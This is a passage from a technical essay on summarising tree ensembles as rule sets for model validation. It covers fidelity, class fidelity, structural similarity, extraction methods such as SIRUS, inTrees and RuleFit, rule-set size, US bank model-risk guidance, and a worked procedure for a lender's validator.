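Vidal and colleagues remove every split that has no training cases on one side (last column of the table). This reduces the average number of leaves from 227 to 16, so more than nine-tenths of the exact tree's leaves describe combinations of feature values that never occurred in the training data. Some of these combinations are impossible, such as a pregnant man, and others are only rare.

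Pruning doesn't change the prediction for any training case, so the pruned tree still agrees with the forest's vote on all the training data, but it is no longer equivalent to the forest. Vidal and colleagues report accuracy on new cases for both, but not fidelity. On breast cancer, accuracy fell from 95.3% for the forest to 94.3% for the pruned tree, so the two disagreed on at least 1% of new patients. On the other five data sets, accuracy was the same to within about half a percentage point, but the tree and the forest could have disagreed more often than that, because cases that only the tree gets right offset cases that only the forest gets right.

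A validator may find both trees useful. The pruned tree is easier to read, but the validator can use the exact one to check what holds for every possible applicant, such as whether the collections field can ever change a prediction.

### Diagrams and circuits

Some ensembles have no short rule set that reproduces them exactly, however much computing time is available. For example, suppose a forest has 11 trees that each test a different yes-or-no variable and vote "default" if the answer is yes. The forest predicts default when at least six answers are yes. An exact rule set for "default" needs 462 rules, one for each group of six variables. With 21 trees, it needs 352,716.

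A decision diagram avoids much of this repetition because, unlike in a decision tree, different paths can lead to the same node. For the 11 votes, it needs only 36 nodes, one for each combination of yes and no counts that leaves the majority undecided. *Large Random Forests* (2019) describes how to build such a diagram for a whole forest, starting from an empty forest and merging in one tree at a time. Forest GUMP, a tool described in *Language-Driven Engineering An Interdisciplinary Software Development Paradigm* (2024), lets people without programming experience build and view these diagrams.

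Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, turn the majority vote into a logic circuit, a network of "and" and "or" operations. They first write each tree as a formula that is true when the tree votes for a given class. A sorting network then moves the true results ahead of the false ones. With eight trees, the fourth result after sorting is true exactly when at least four trees voted for the class. For *n* trees, *k* classes and tree formulas with a total size of *S*, the size of the circuits grows in proportion to

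$$S+nk\log^2 n$$

This is far slower than the growth in the number of rules. Ji and Darwiche also found their method much faster than earlier ones that compile a forest into a decision graph. If two classes tie, the circuits assign the case to both, which matters when comparing them with rules.

Reusing intermediate results makes the circuit compact but also hard to read. Its main use is to answer questions about individual decisions, such as how few variables would have to change to reverse a decision. To answer these questions, Ji and Darwiche convert the forest into a more restricted form, but they have no useful upper limit on how long the conversion takes.

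### Smaller ensembles with the same predictions

An ensemble can also be simplified without changing its predictions by keeping some of its trees and giving them new weights. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2024) alternates between two programs to do this. The first looks for a small group of weighted trees that agrees with the original ensemble on a finite list of inputs. The second searches the whole input space for an input on which the two ensembles differ. A solver chooses one leaf in each tree so that the leaves' conditions are compatible and the ensembles' predictions differ. If the solver finds such an input, it is added to the list and the first program runs again. If the solver proves that none exists, the two ensembles predict the same class everywhere.

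For ensembles of 50 trees trained with AdaBoost, an older form of boosting, the faster version of this procedure needed an average of 2 to 47 searches, depending on the data set. Every search but the last found an input on which the ensembles differed, even though they agreed on every input already on the list, so agreement on a sample does not establish that two ensembles are equivalent.

How many trees can be removed depends on their depth. On the FICO data, Emine and colleagues reduced an AdaBoost ensemble of 1,000 one-test trees to 18 trees. Those data contain only 17 variables, all yes-or-no, so most of the 1,000 trees must have repeated the same tests. For gradient boosting with 200 trees of three levels, 68% of the trees remained on average, which is far too many to read. The guarantee covers only the predicted class. The new weights change the scores, so a lender that moved its threshold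 from 50% to 25% would need a new proof.

*PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) made the search faster by accepting any input on which the ensembles differ, whereas the earlier version looked for the largest difference. The new version was at least 37 times as fast in every comparison. For forests of 200 trees, it finished within 20 hours on 10 of 11 data sets, while both versions finished in that time on only five.

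Akkerman and colleagues' method can also add newly grown trees and limit the inputs on which equality must hold. On the FICO data, they reduced a forest of 100 two-level trees to 58 with full equality. Three trees were enough when they exempted inputs for which the forest's scores for the two classes differed by 0.1 or less. If the scores are probabilities, this would exempt applicants with a default probability between 45% and 55%. Akkerman and colleagues argue that equally accurate models often disagree on such cases, so copying the forest's decisions there preserves an arbitrary choice. That gives a validator reason to examine these cases, because the lender still accepts or rejects those applicants.

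A second option exempts implausible inputs, such as pregnant men, from the guarantee. The program identifies them with an isolation forest, a set of trees that detects outliers by how few splits are needed to separate them from other cases. In one FICO test, four trees were enough when the isolation forest was set to class 40% of cases as outliers, but a guarantee that leaves out so many cases is of limited use.

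The same kind of search could test a short rule list. A rule list can be written as a tree, so a solver could look for an applicant whom the list and the ensemble classify differently. Most short lists would fail immediately, but the validator would get an example of the failure. Limiting the search to plausible inputs would make the example one that might really occur.

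## Same predictions for different reasons

Rules and an ensemble can agree on every test case and still rely on different variables. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give a simple example with two perfectly correlated inputs. The source model uses one input and its explanation uses the other, yet fidelity is 100%.

Suppose a lender's data include each applicant's missed payments and a warning that a credit bureau issues exactly when a borrower has missed two or more. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 have missed that many. Every tree in the ensemble tests for the warning, while the extracted rule is "if the borrower missed two or more payments, predict default". The rule matches the ensemble's predictions for all 1,000 applicants, and therefore in every subgroup.

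Then the bureau changes its criteria. It still issues 200 warnings, but no longer to the same 200 people. If each of two yes-or-no inputs is true for a share *q* of applicants and *ρ* is the correlation between them, fidelity is

$$F = 1-2q(1-q)(1-\rho)$$

| Correlation between warning and missed payments | Applicants with only one of the two | Fidelity | Class fidelity, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
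| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 32 | 96.8% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 84% | 60% |
| 0 | 320 | 68% | 20% |

In this example kappa equals the correlation, so the 68% agreement in the last row is no better than chance. The rule may well stay accurate, because missed payments still predict default, while the ensemble gets worse. A validator who read only the rule would have no reason to ask what happens if the bureau changes its criteria.

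Lakkaraju and colleagues also measured the loss on real data by building explanations of a neural network from one population, such as defendants in one US state, and testing them on another. The fidelity of rule sets from MUSE, an existing method, fell from 75% to 59% for defendants, from 66% to 51% for students and from 79% to 61% for patients. The higher figures were measured on the cases used to build the rules, so part of each drop is probably ordinary overfitting. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe the results for random forests and boosted trees as similar.

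A random forest rarely relies on only one of two correlated inputs, because its random choice of variables leads some trees to test the warning and others the missed payments. A short rule list that keeps only one of the two describes part of the forest correctly and omits the rest. If the inputs later diverge, the trees will disagree, and the list doesn't show which group will win the vote.

### Measuring structural similarity

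Structural similarity is the degree to which the rules use the same variables, conditions or paths as the source ensemble. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, by Bonasera and Carrizosa, introduces two measures of it. The first is the share of trees with at least one full root-to-leaf path among the rules, and the second is the share with at least one condition in the rules. Both require the thresholds to match exactly.

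Suppose the rule list is "if the borrower missed two or more payments and owes more than 40% of income, predict default; otherwise repay". The forest has three trees:

| Tree | First test | Next test if yes | Next test if no | Full path in the list | Condition in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two or more missed payments | debts above 40% | under a year in the job | yes | yes |
| 2 | two or more missed payments | debts above 45% | has a guarantor | no | yes |
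| 3 | debts above 35% | one or more missed payments | under two years in the job | no | no |

The list contains a full path from one of the three trees (33%) and a condition from two of them (67%). Tree 3 counts as unrepresented, although it uses the same variables as tree 1.

A third measure compares how often, and how near the root, two trees use each variable. Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, define the use of variable *v* in tree *i*, and the distance between trees *i* and *j*, as

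$$U_i(v)=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{k:\,s_i(k)=v}\frac{1}{2^{\,l_i(k)-1}}, \qquad d(i,j)=\sum_v\bigl(U_i(v)-U_j(v)\bigr)^2$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>*(*k*) is the variable that node *k* tests, *l<sub>i</sub>*(*k*) is the node's level (the root is level 1), and *L<sub>i</sub>* is the number of levels of tests in the tree. A test at the root has a weight of 1, and a test one level down has a weight of one half. In tree 1, missed payments therefore score 0.5, and debts and time in the job score 0.25 each.

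Trees 2 and 3 are both at a distance of 0.125 from tree 1, even though only tree 2 shares an exact condition with it. If a copy of tree 1 tested the bureau's warning instead of missed payments, its distance from tree 1 would be 0.5, although the two trees would give every applicant the same prediction as long as those two inputs coincide. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) points out that cruder measures, which compare only which variables the trees use, give a distance of zero for any two trees with the same variables, whatever their thresholds.

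None of these measures uses predictions. Swapping "default" and "repay" in every leaf of tree 1 would reverse all its predictions but leave its distance from the original at zero. The boosted model from the previous section shows the same problem without this artificial change. It has three trees with one test each and predicts default when at least two of the three conditions hold.

| Rules | Trees with a full path in the rules | Trees with a condition in the rules | Fidelity | Class fidelity, flagged |
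|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rules with one condition each | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 0% |
| Three rules with two conditions each | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The one-condition rules copy a path from every tree but fail to flag any of the applicants the model flags. The two-condition rules give the same prediction as the model for every possible input, even though they contain no full path from any tree.

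### Selecting rules for shared structure

Bonasera and Carrizosa's extraction method uses integer programming, which here means finding the best combination of yes-or-no decisions about which rules to keep. Every training case must match exactly one of the chosen rules, as it would in a single tree, and the user sets a maximum number of rules. Within those limits, the program maximises

$$\sum_j z_j\left[\lambda\,\phi_j-(1-\lambda)\,\xi_j\right]$$

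The variable *z<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the program keeps rule *j* and 0 otherwise. The loss *ξ<sub>j</sub>* is the number of matching training cases that the rule misclassifies, and the stability *φ<sub>j</sub>* measures how many tests the rule shares with the forest's other rules. For each other rule, the program divides twice the number of shared tests by the total number of tests in the two rules, then adds up the results. For example, a two-test rule would have a stability of 1 + 2/3 ≈ 1.67 if the forest had only two other rules, one with the same two tests and one with just one of them. The program puts loss and stability on the same scale, and *λ* is 0.5 in the experiments, which weights them equally.

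Misclassification here means disagreement with real outcomes, so the formula doesn't measure agreement with the forest's predictions. But its stability term rewards shared structure, which gives the method an advantage on its inventors' two measures.

They tested it on 14 two-class data sets, with forests of 500 two-level trees and at most four rules. The last column of the averages below is an F1 score comparing the variables in the rules with the 5% of variables that matter most in the forest.

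| Method | Fidelity | Trees with a condition in the rules | Trees with a full path in the rules | Match with important variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | 89.3% | 35.5% | 2.1% | 0.55 |
| RuleFit | 90.3% | 17.8% | 0.8% | 0.26 |
| SIRUS | 94.6% | 6.4% | 0.6% | 0.57 |
| Node harvest | 82.1% | 11.2% | 0.5% | 0.15 |

SIRUS agreed with the forest most often and best matched its important variables, but it shared conditions with the fewest trees. Much of that low score probably reflects slightly different thresholds, because SIRUS grows its own forest with a few fixed cut points, which will seldom equal the source forest's thresholds exactly. A slightly different threshold matters far less than a different variable, so the low score is not clear evidence that SIRUS makes the same predictions for different reasons.

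The ranking changed on 22 regression data sets, with three-level trees and up to 15 rules. Integer programming and RuleFit gave the predictions closest to the forest's, each with a mean squared difference of 0.047 when the outcome was scaled to a variance of 1. SIRUS had the largest difference, 0.092. Integer programming again scored highest on both of its own measures, as its rules included a condition from 73.1% of the trees and a full path from 6.9%. Across the two experiments, methods that shared more conditions with the forest did not consistently match its predictions more closely.

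### Twelve methods compared

Mairhöfer and colleagues made a much larger comparison that covers both kinds of similarity. They tested 12 methods: a linear model, five kinds of tree trained on the forest's predictions (oracle coaching), two methods that represent the forest by one tree, and inTrees, SIRUS, node harvest and RuleFit. They ran these on 11 simulations, repeated 100 times each, and on 67 public data sets with ten-fold cross-validation.

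To measure the difference in structure, the study compared the summary with each tree in the forest, calculated the share of all variables that only one of the two used, and averaged these shares over the trees. For example, if there are 20 variables, the summary uses three, a tree uses five and they have two in common, they differ on four variables, or 20%.

| Task | Closest to the forest's predictions | Closest to its use of variables |
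|---|---|---|
| Regression, 28 data sets | SLIM | representative tree, then SIRUS |
| Classification, 39 data sets | inTrees, then CTree and OC-CART | representative tree, then inTrees |

SLIM had the smallest prediction error relative to the forest on 23 of the 28 regression data sets. It is an oracle-coached tree with a linear equation in each leaf, so it can follow a gradual trend that an ordinary tree can only approximate in steps. Because of these equations, its output is not a set of plain if-then rules, and its small number of splits understates how much a reader has to take in. A single linear model was among the best three methods on 14 of the data sets but beat SLIM on only three.

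In classification, inTrees had the best mean rank for agreement. It did best on the 13 smallest data sets and on the 13 with the most variables, while CTree did best on the 13 with the fewest variables and OC-CART on the 13 largest. Mairhöfer and colleagues present these patterns as descriptive. Because inTrees also ranked second for structural similarity, a user did not have to give up much of one kind of similarity to get the other.

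The representative tree is the member of the forest with the smallest average distance from the others, using the depth-weighted distance above. It best preserved the forest's use of variables in both kinds of task, but its predictions matched the forest's comparatively poorly in regression. This is expected because the method selects the tree for its variables, and a single tree lacks the averaging that smooths the forest's predictions. In two regression simulations, it preserved the forest's structure better than any other method but reproduced its predictions least well.

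Such a tree can also be far too large to read. In a simulation with 100 variables, 92 of them pure noise, the tree had a median of 671 splits and used all 92 noise variables. Mairhöfer and colleagues treat the use of noise variables as a fault in a method, which is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about the data. But a validator needs to know if the forest relies on noise, so a summary that hides this is worse for that purpose. Using several representative trees could improve the predictions. Kronziel and colleagues tested groups of up to ten trees and found that larger groups generally agreed better with the forest.

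In one simulation, two of 20 variables determine the class through an "exclusive or": the class depends on whether exactly one of them is true. RuleFit agreed best with the forest's predictions but had low structural similarity to the forest.

### Limits of the comparison

Many results are missing. Only six of the 12 methods could run on the classification tasks, so inTrees leads only five competitors and an ordinary decision tree included for reference. SLIM, SIRUS and node harvest could not run on these tasks. Node harvest produced results on only 13 of the 28 regression data sets, and RuleFit and the artificial tree described below on 26 each. The averages include only successful runs, so those of methods that failed on different data sets are not strictly comparable.

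The shared size limits also affected the ranking. The minimum leaf size limited most trees to nine splits, and inTrees and RuleFit were held to a similar number of conditions. Summary sizes still varied, with node harvest reaching a median of 103 components in one simulation. For methods that stayed within the limits, the results show which works best at about nine conditions, but not whether any would do better with 30 rules.

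Mairhöfer and colleagues used recommended or default settings without tuning them to the data, and they note that other settings could change the ranking. They also left OC-CART unpruned.

The depth of the source forests is unclear. The description of the experiments gives a minimum node size of a tenth of the training cases, which would produce trees of about 15 splits if the splits were balanced. But the representative tree with 671 splits came from one of these forests, and the discussion of the results describes that forest's trees as unconstrained. If most of the forests were shallow, they were easier to summarise than the fully grown forests that many packages produce by default, and agreement would be lower for fully grown forests.

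Five of the eight regression simulations come from the paper that introduced one of the competing methods, an artificial tree assembled from the forest's own splits. Two of the comparison's four authors helped to develop that method. The choice of simulations doesn't seem to have favoured it, since it was among the weaker methods for agreement in the regression simulations.

A mean rank does not show how faithful a method is. The best-ranked of six methods could have a fidelity of 95% or 80%, and a validator needs to know which.

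### Does a summary need the right reasons?

On one view, a summary only needs to match the original model's predictions. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a simple model that approximates a black box with high fidelity on a suitable region of the input space. The definition does not mention the variables that either model uses. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that a completely accurate account of a complex model would be as opaque as the model. It argues that people can learn from approximate explanations, provided they know where these depart from the original, just as scientists learn from idealised models that are false in known ways.

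Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation model may use completely different variables from the original model even when their predictions are nearly identical. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without depending on race except through those correlations. Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Research has found that explanations that agree closely with a model's predictions can mislead the people who review it.

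*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that people who want to contest a decision need a specific step in the reasoning to dispute, and that an explanation with no formal relationship to that reasoning cannot supply one. In the lender's case, a rejected applicant might prove that the record of missed payments is wrong and be rejected again because of the bureau's warning.

High agreement is some evidence that rules use the same variables as the ensemble, even when they were learned from its predictions alone. In the bureau example, if the best substitute for the warning had a correlation of only 0.5 with it, a rule based on that substitute could not have a kappa above 0.5. The evidence is weakest where close substitutes exist. Rules taken from trees often get their conditions straight from the ensemble. Some critics claim that any match between an explanation and the model's reasoning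 is a matter of chance, as *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises their case, but that is too strong for both kinds of rules. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns that correlated variables often lead explanations to use different variables from the black box, but does not conclude that such explanations are always useless.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a reason. If a reason is a step in the calculation, the two-condition rules don't give the boosted model's reasons, because they don't reproduce any path through its trees. But a validator needs to know how changing a variable affects the prediction, and the rules show this because they respond to every change in an applicant's details exactly as the model does. Agreement on all possible inputs would guarantee that they do, but a test set can't, because correlated inputs rarely vary separately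 there.

For numerical predictions, Lakkaraju and colleagues prove a version of this that does not require perfect agreement. Suppose the predictions of the rules and the source model differ by at most *ε* on average, even after someone alters a few variables of each case by small amounts, in whatever way makes the predictions differ most. Then changing any one variable by a small amount changes the two predictions by amounts that differ by at most 2*ε* on average. If two predicted default probabilities stayed within three percentage points of each other, for example, the changes in them would differ by at most six points.

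Their own method therefore selects rules for agreement on altered cases as well as real ones. On the data about defendants, a single rule set had a fidelity of 64% in the original state, well below MUSE's 75%, but lost only three points in the other state. Using several rule sets, one for each group of similar defendants, raised fidelity to 82% in the original state and 77% in the other. In a further test, the source model was itself a rule set, so they could count how many of its rules an explanation recovered. The single rule set recovered 6.2 on average, against 4.4 for MUSE.

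A validator can test the bureau's warning in the same way as the collections field, by changing only the warning in real applications. The altered applications could not occur under the bureau's current criteria, so a test restricted to realistic cases would leave them out. Whether they are worth testing depends on whether those criteria could change, and the validator cannot tell this from the lender's data.

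## How many rules validators need

Keeping more rules could lower a validator's risk of missing something like the bureau's warning, but someone has to read them. The right number depends on how much disagreement with the ensemble the validator can accept and how much a reader can take in.

### Measuring size

Studies usually measure size by the number of rules, and many also count conditions because rules differ in length. The table compares two lists from the first loan example whose predictions are identical for every applicant. The last row assumes that the reader starts at the top and reads every condition of each rule until a rule matches.

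| | "D, C, A, otherwise repay" | "A, otherwise repay" |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, including the default rule | 4 | 2 |
| Conditions per ordinary rule | 2 | 2 |
| Total conditions | 6 | 2 |
| Distinct conditions | 5 | 2 |
| Average conditions read per applicant | 3.2 | 2 |

In the longer list, 600 of the 1,000 borrowers match the first rule, so two conditions are enough to decide each of their cases. The 200 borrowers who match neither of the first two rules require all six conditions.

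*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) uses the same two counts: the conditions in the whole model and the average number consulted for one prediction. On 12 data sets, most of them medical, XGBoost models averaged 1,773 conditions and random forests averaged 8,759.

The number of rules each case matches is another measure, and it matters most in a rule set, where a reader has to find and combine all the matching rules to explain one prediction.

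### The best fidelity at each size

For a given ensemble and population, the best fidelity that any rule set *R* of size *k* or less can reach is

$$F^*(k)=\max_{\text{size}(R)\,\le\, k} F(R)$$

This curve never falls as *k* grows, because any set allowed under a limit of 10 rules is also allowed under a limit of 11. An added rule changes predictions only for cases that match it, so it cannot raise fidelity by more than its coverage. If the default rule alone agrees with the ensemble on 95% of applicants, and each further rule covers at most 1%, reaching 99% takes at least four more rules.

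Finding the best set of every size is impractical for a realistic ensemble, so the curve itself is usually unknown. Each extraction method supplies points on or below it. These are Obregon's averages for random forests on 23 data sets:

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Total conditions | Rules matched per covered case | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefragTrees | 3.2 | 4.9 | 18 | 1.5 | 0.76 |
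| inTrees | 14.9 | 2.6 | 43 | 3.7 | 0.88 |
| RCProb | 20.0 | 4.4 | 112 | 5.2 | 0.92 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 35.8 | 3.4 | 149 | 4.3 | 0.91 |

Agreement with the forest is 12 points higher with 15 rules than with about three, and about three points higher again with 20. RuleCOSI+ has almost twice as many rules as RCProb but agrees with the forest slightly less often. This is consistent with the definition of the curve, because the two methods search differently and neither searches for the most faithful set of a given size. Some of the extra rules in RuleCOSI+ may improve its fit to real outcomes without improving its agreement with the forest.

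The comparison depends on whether size is measured in rules or conditions. RCProb has 44% fewer rules than RuleCOSI+ but only 25% fewer conditions, because its rules are longer. inTrees has three-quarters as many rules as RCProb but fewer than half as many conditions. A validator who switches from inTrees to RCProb reads about 70 more conditions and gains about three points of fidelity.

For gradient boosting, RCProb and inTrees had nearly the same number of rules, 14.5 and 13.7, but fidelities of 91.0% and 86.5%. RuleCOSI+ reached 92.0% with 25.7 rules. Rule count alone is therefore a poor indicator of fidelity, even among rule sets extracted from the same ensembles.

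Rule counts also vary widely around these averages from one data set to another. RCProb's lists from random forests averaged 3.9 rules on a credit data set and 62.4 on a spam email data set. RuleCOSI+ lists averaged 3.4 and 114.9 rules on the same data sets. An average of 20 rules therefore does not indicate how many a particular ensemble needs.

The size of the ensemble can also affect how complex the extracted rules are. *A Rule Extraction Technique Applied to Ensembles of Neural Networks, Random Forests* (2021) varied the number of models in an ensemble from 25 to 150. On a data set of Australian credit applications, the rules extracted from boosted trees became more complex as the number of trees grew, while those from random forests changed much less. This difference is unsurprising, because only boosted trees are trained to correct the errors of earlier trees.

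### Setting the number and depth of rules

*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* presents a method that lets the user set the size directly. As in TE2Rules, every node of every tree is a candidate rule. The method gives each selected rule a weight and solves

$$\min\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\Bigl(y_i-\sum_{j}w_j\,\mu_j\,\mathbf 1[\,i\text{ matches }j\,]\Bigr)^2+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_j w_j^2 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{j\text{ selected}}a_j\le K$$

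Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the real outcome for case *i* minus the average outcome. The constant *μ<sub>j</sub>* is the average of these values over the training cases that match rule *j*, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the rule's weight, which is zero unless the method selects the rule. The second term discourages large weights.

The constraint limits the size of the rule set. If every *a<sub>j</sub>* is 1, *K* is the maximum number of rules. If *a<sub>j</sub>* is the number of tests on the path, *K* limits the total number of conditions, which leads the method to select shorter rules. *a<sub>j</sub>* can also be the number of distinct variables in the rule. Once the method selects a node, it cannot select another further down the same branch. It can therefore stop after two tests in one place and after five in another, whereas RuleFit and similar methods keep or drop each path at its full length.

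The user can run the method for many values of *K* and plot the results. An approximate version of the algorithm computed solutions for 50 settings in under five minutes for ensembles of up to 500 trees with seven levels. On a wind data set, accuracy rose steeply up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that.

The main example predicts household income from survey answers. A boosted ensemble of 500 six-level trees has up to 32,000 rules and an R² of 0.55 on new cases. Ten rules extracted from it have an R² of 0.50, and a single tree with four rules has 0.28. For length of stay in intensive care, ten rules have an R² of 0.31, compared with 0.32 for an ensemble of 1,000 trees. Across 25 data sets, cutting an ensemble to ten rules lowered R² by a median of about 10%.

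All of these figures measure accuracy on real outcomes. They suggest something about fidelity only under a further assumption, for example that the ensemble's remaining errors are pure noise, unrelated to either model's predictions. The squared error of the rules would then equal the ensemble's squared error plus the squared distance between the two models. In the income example, with the variance of income set to 1, that gives

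$$0.50 = 0.45 + 0.05, \qquad R^2_{\text{fidelity}} = 1-\frac{0.05}{0.55}\approx 0.91$$

The same calculation gives 0.97 for the intensive-care rules. Both estimates would be too high if the rules corrected some of the ensemble's errors, because the two models would then differ more. A validator can avoid assuming that the rules correct none of these errors by replacing the outcomes *y<sub>i</sub>* with the ensemble's predictions, which makes the same program select rules for fidelity.

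The ten intensive-care rules predict a patient's stay by starting from the average and adding or subtracting days for each rule that matches. A reader may have to check all 19 conditions in the rules for each patient, because the prediction uses every matching rule.

Four of the ten rules use the number of different diagnosis codes a patient has. For example, having more than 21 adds 1.86 days, and having seven or fewer subtracts 0.85. The study describes its inputs as information from the first 24 hours in intensive care. But hospitals often finalise these codes for billing after discharge, when a longer stay may have produced more of them. If the study used codes finalised after discharge, the model has a leak like the one through the collections field. A validator who read these ten rules would know to ask when the hospital recorded the codes.

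### Summaries of one or two rules

In answer set programming, a user states in logic what a good rule set must look like, and a general-purpose solver searches for one. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, apply it to random forests and boosted trees from LightGBM. Like inTrees, their program takes candidate rules from the trees' paths and labels them by real outcomes. It discards rules that have more than 10 conditions or match fewer than 2% of cases. The solver then chooses among the rest for accuracy and coverage. A user can add a requirement, such as a limit of 30 conditions in total, with one more line.

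On 14 data sets, the resulting sets were extremely small. These averages compare them with RuleFit, whose count also includes some terms that are plain input variables:

| Method | Rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer set programming, random forest | 1.2 | 79% |
| Answer set programming, LightGBM | 1.2 | 82% |
| RuleFit, random forest | 308 | 95% |

The 79% fidelity with about one rule partly reflects rules that did not distinguish between cases. On four data sets, the detailed figures for random forests imply that the rules gave every case the same prediction, because the one selected rule and the default rule both predicted the more common class. Fidelity on these data sets was between 53% and 69%, which is the share of cases that the forest assigned to that class.

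The census data show the same problem in another form. The rules agreed with the forest on 97% of people, but when they predicted a high income, the forest did too only 4% of the time. Together with a class fidelity of 61%, these figures imply that the forest predicted a high income for only about one person in 500. A summary that never predicted a high income would therefore have agreed with the forest on about 99.8% of people.

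The small size probably reflects the objective more than the data. One version of the objective that Takemura and Inoue describe divides each rule's accuracy by its length and by the number of selected rules, so fewer and shorter rules can raise the score even if they leave much of the forest undescribed. The selection criteria did not include agreement with the ensemble, which Takemura and Inoue suggest adding to improve fidelity. A validator who adds it should include class fidelity, because overall fidelity would still favour the empty summary for the census forest.

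### How much people can read

Condition counts measure how much work a reader must do, but Krishnamoorthy notes that they don't capture the difficulty of each condition or the reader's familiarity with the subject. Experiments with readers can show more. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people rule sets about fictional aliens so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what the rules predicted, check a suggested answer, or decide whether a change in the inputs would affect it.

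More complex rule sets mainly slowed people down and had less effect on how often they were right. Among the kinds of complexity, new concepts defined within the rules had a greater effect than repeated variables. Introducing a term such as "overstretched borrower" for a combination of conditions could therefore shorten a rule list without making it quicker to use.

Those tasks require a reader to apply a whole rule set to a case. Validators often have the easier task of judging whether each rule makes sense on its own. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of review in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*. They derived 126 rules that predict hospital deaths among intensive-care patients and asked 15 clinicians to judge how the risk for patients matching each rule compared with the risk for all patients.

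The clinicians mostly agreed with the data. Where they disagreed most, Gennatas and colleagues found one wrongly coded variable and one hidden confounder, a factor outside the model that distorted a relationship in the data. Removing the rules with the most disagreement improved predictions on other data. The clinicians compared the rules with their medical knowledge, so the study did not measure fidelity, but the disagreements revealed the sort of mistakes validators look for.

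*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* adopts a limit of about 25 rules so that people can examine them by hand. This limit may be too strict for some purposes, because experts can review more than a hundred rules separately. This is much harder with a long rule list, where the meaning of each rule depends on the earlier ones. A set in which every rule predicts the same class, like those of TE2Rules, suits separate review better.

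### What US bank regulators ask for

On April 17, 2026, three US regulators revised their joint guidance on how banks should manage model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, treats validation as a combination of assessing a model's conceptual soundness, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it over time. It covers statistical models and non-generative, non-agentic AI, so it applies to a lender's tree ensemble.

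Rule extraction fits best under conceptual soundness. According to the guidance, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models than evaluating the theory behind the design. The guidance does not specify which interpretability measures to use, and it sets no threshold for fidelity or number of rules.

The guidance is also not binding. Under its terms, banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although regulators can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank therefore cannot justify a summary by citing a figure in the guidance and has to explain why its own tolerance is suitable.

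*Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024), which is based on experience under the earlier guidance, describes how a bank can start from a model's purpose and what could go wrong, translate each risk into something measurable, and set an acceptable limit for it. Riskier models need more thorough validation. For rule extraction, this means the required fidelity should depend on the consequences of overlooking part of the ensemble's behaviour.

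### A procedure for choosing a rule set

Suppose a lender's ensemble flags 5% of applicants. The validator has plenty of past applications that nobody used to train the ensemble or extract the rules. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set a tolerance for each class before looking at any results.
2. Extract rule sets of several sizes and compare them on one group of applicants.
3. Choose the smallest set that meets every tolerance.
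4. Test that set once on a second group, and inspect the disagreements.
5. Report the size, the class fidelities and the cases that the rules leave unexplained.

When the ensemble flags an applicant and the rules do not, the lender turns that applicant down for reasons missing from the summary. The validator therefore requires the rules to reproduce at least 85% of the ensemble's flags. The rules may flag at most 1.5% of the applicants whom the ensemble does not flag, since these extra flags would make the ensemble look stricter than it is.

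*Comparing sizes.* On the first 10,000 applicants, the ensemble flags 500. All the ordinary rules predict default, and the default rule predicts repayment.

| Ordinary rules | Total conditions | Ensemble's flags reproduced | Extra flags | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) | 0 | 95.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 300 (60%) | 100 | 97.0% |
| 8 | 19 | 410 (82%) | 90 | 98.2% |
| 15 | 41 | 455 (91%) | 95 | 98.6% |
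| 30 | 96 | 462 (92%) | 120 | 98.4% |

The set of 15 rules is the smallest that meets both tolerances. Three rules would have been enough if the validator had asked only for 97% overall fidelity, but they miss 40% of the flagged applicants. Going from 15 to 30 rules gives the validator more than twice as much to read, and it reproduces seven more flags but adds 25 wrong ones.

A test of the chosen 15 rules uses another 10,000 applicants, of whom the ensemble again flags 500. The rules reproduce 446 of these flags, or 89.2%, with a 95% interval of about 86% to 92%. They also flag 105, or 1.1%, of the applicants the ensemble does not flag. The 89.2% is slightly worse than before, which is normal for a set chosen because it did well. The whole interval is above 85%, so the set still meets that tolerance.

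If the interval had included 85%, the validator could have tested the rules on more applicants, or judged by the estimate alone if they had decided in advance to do so.

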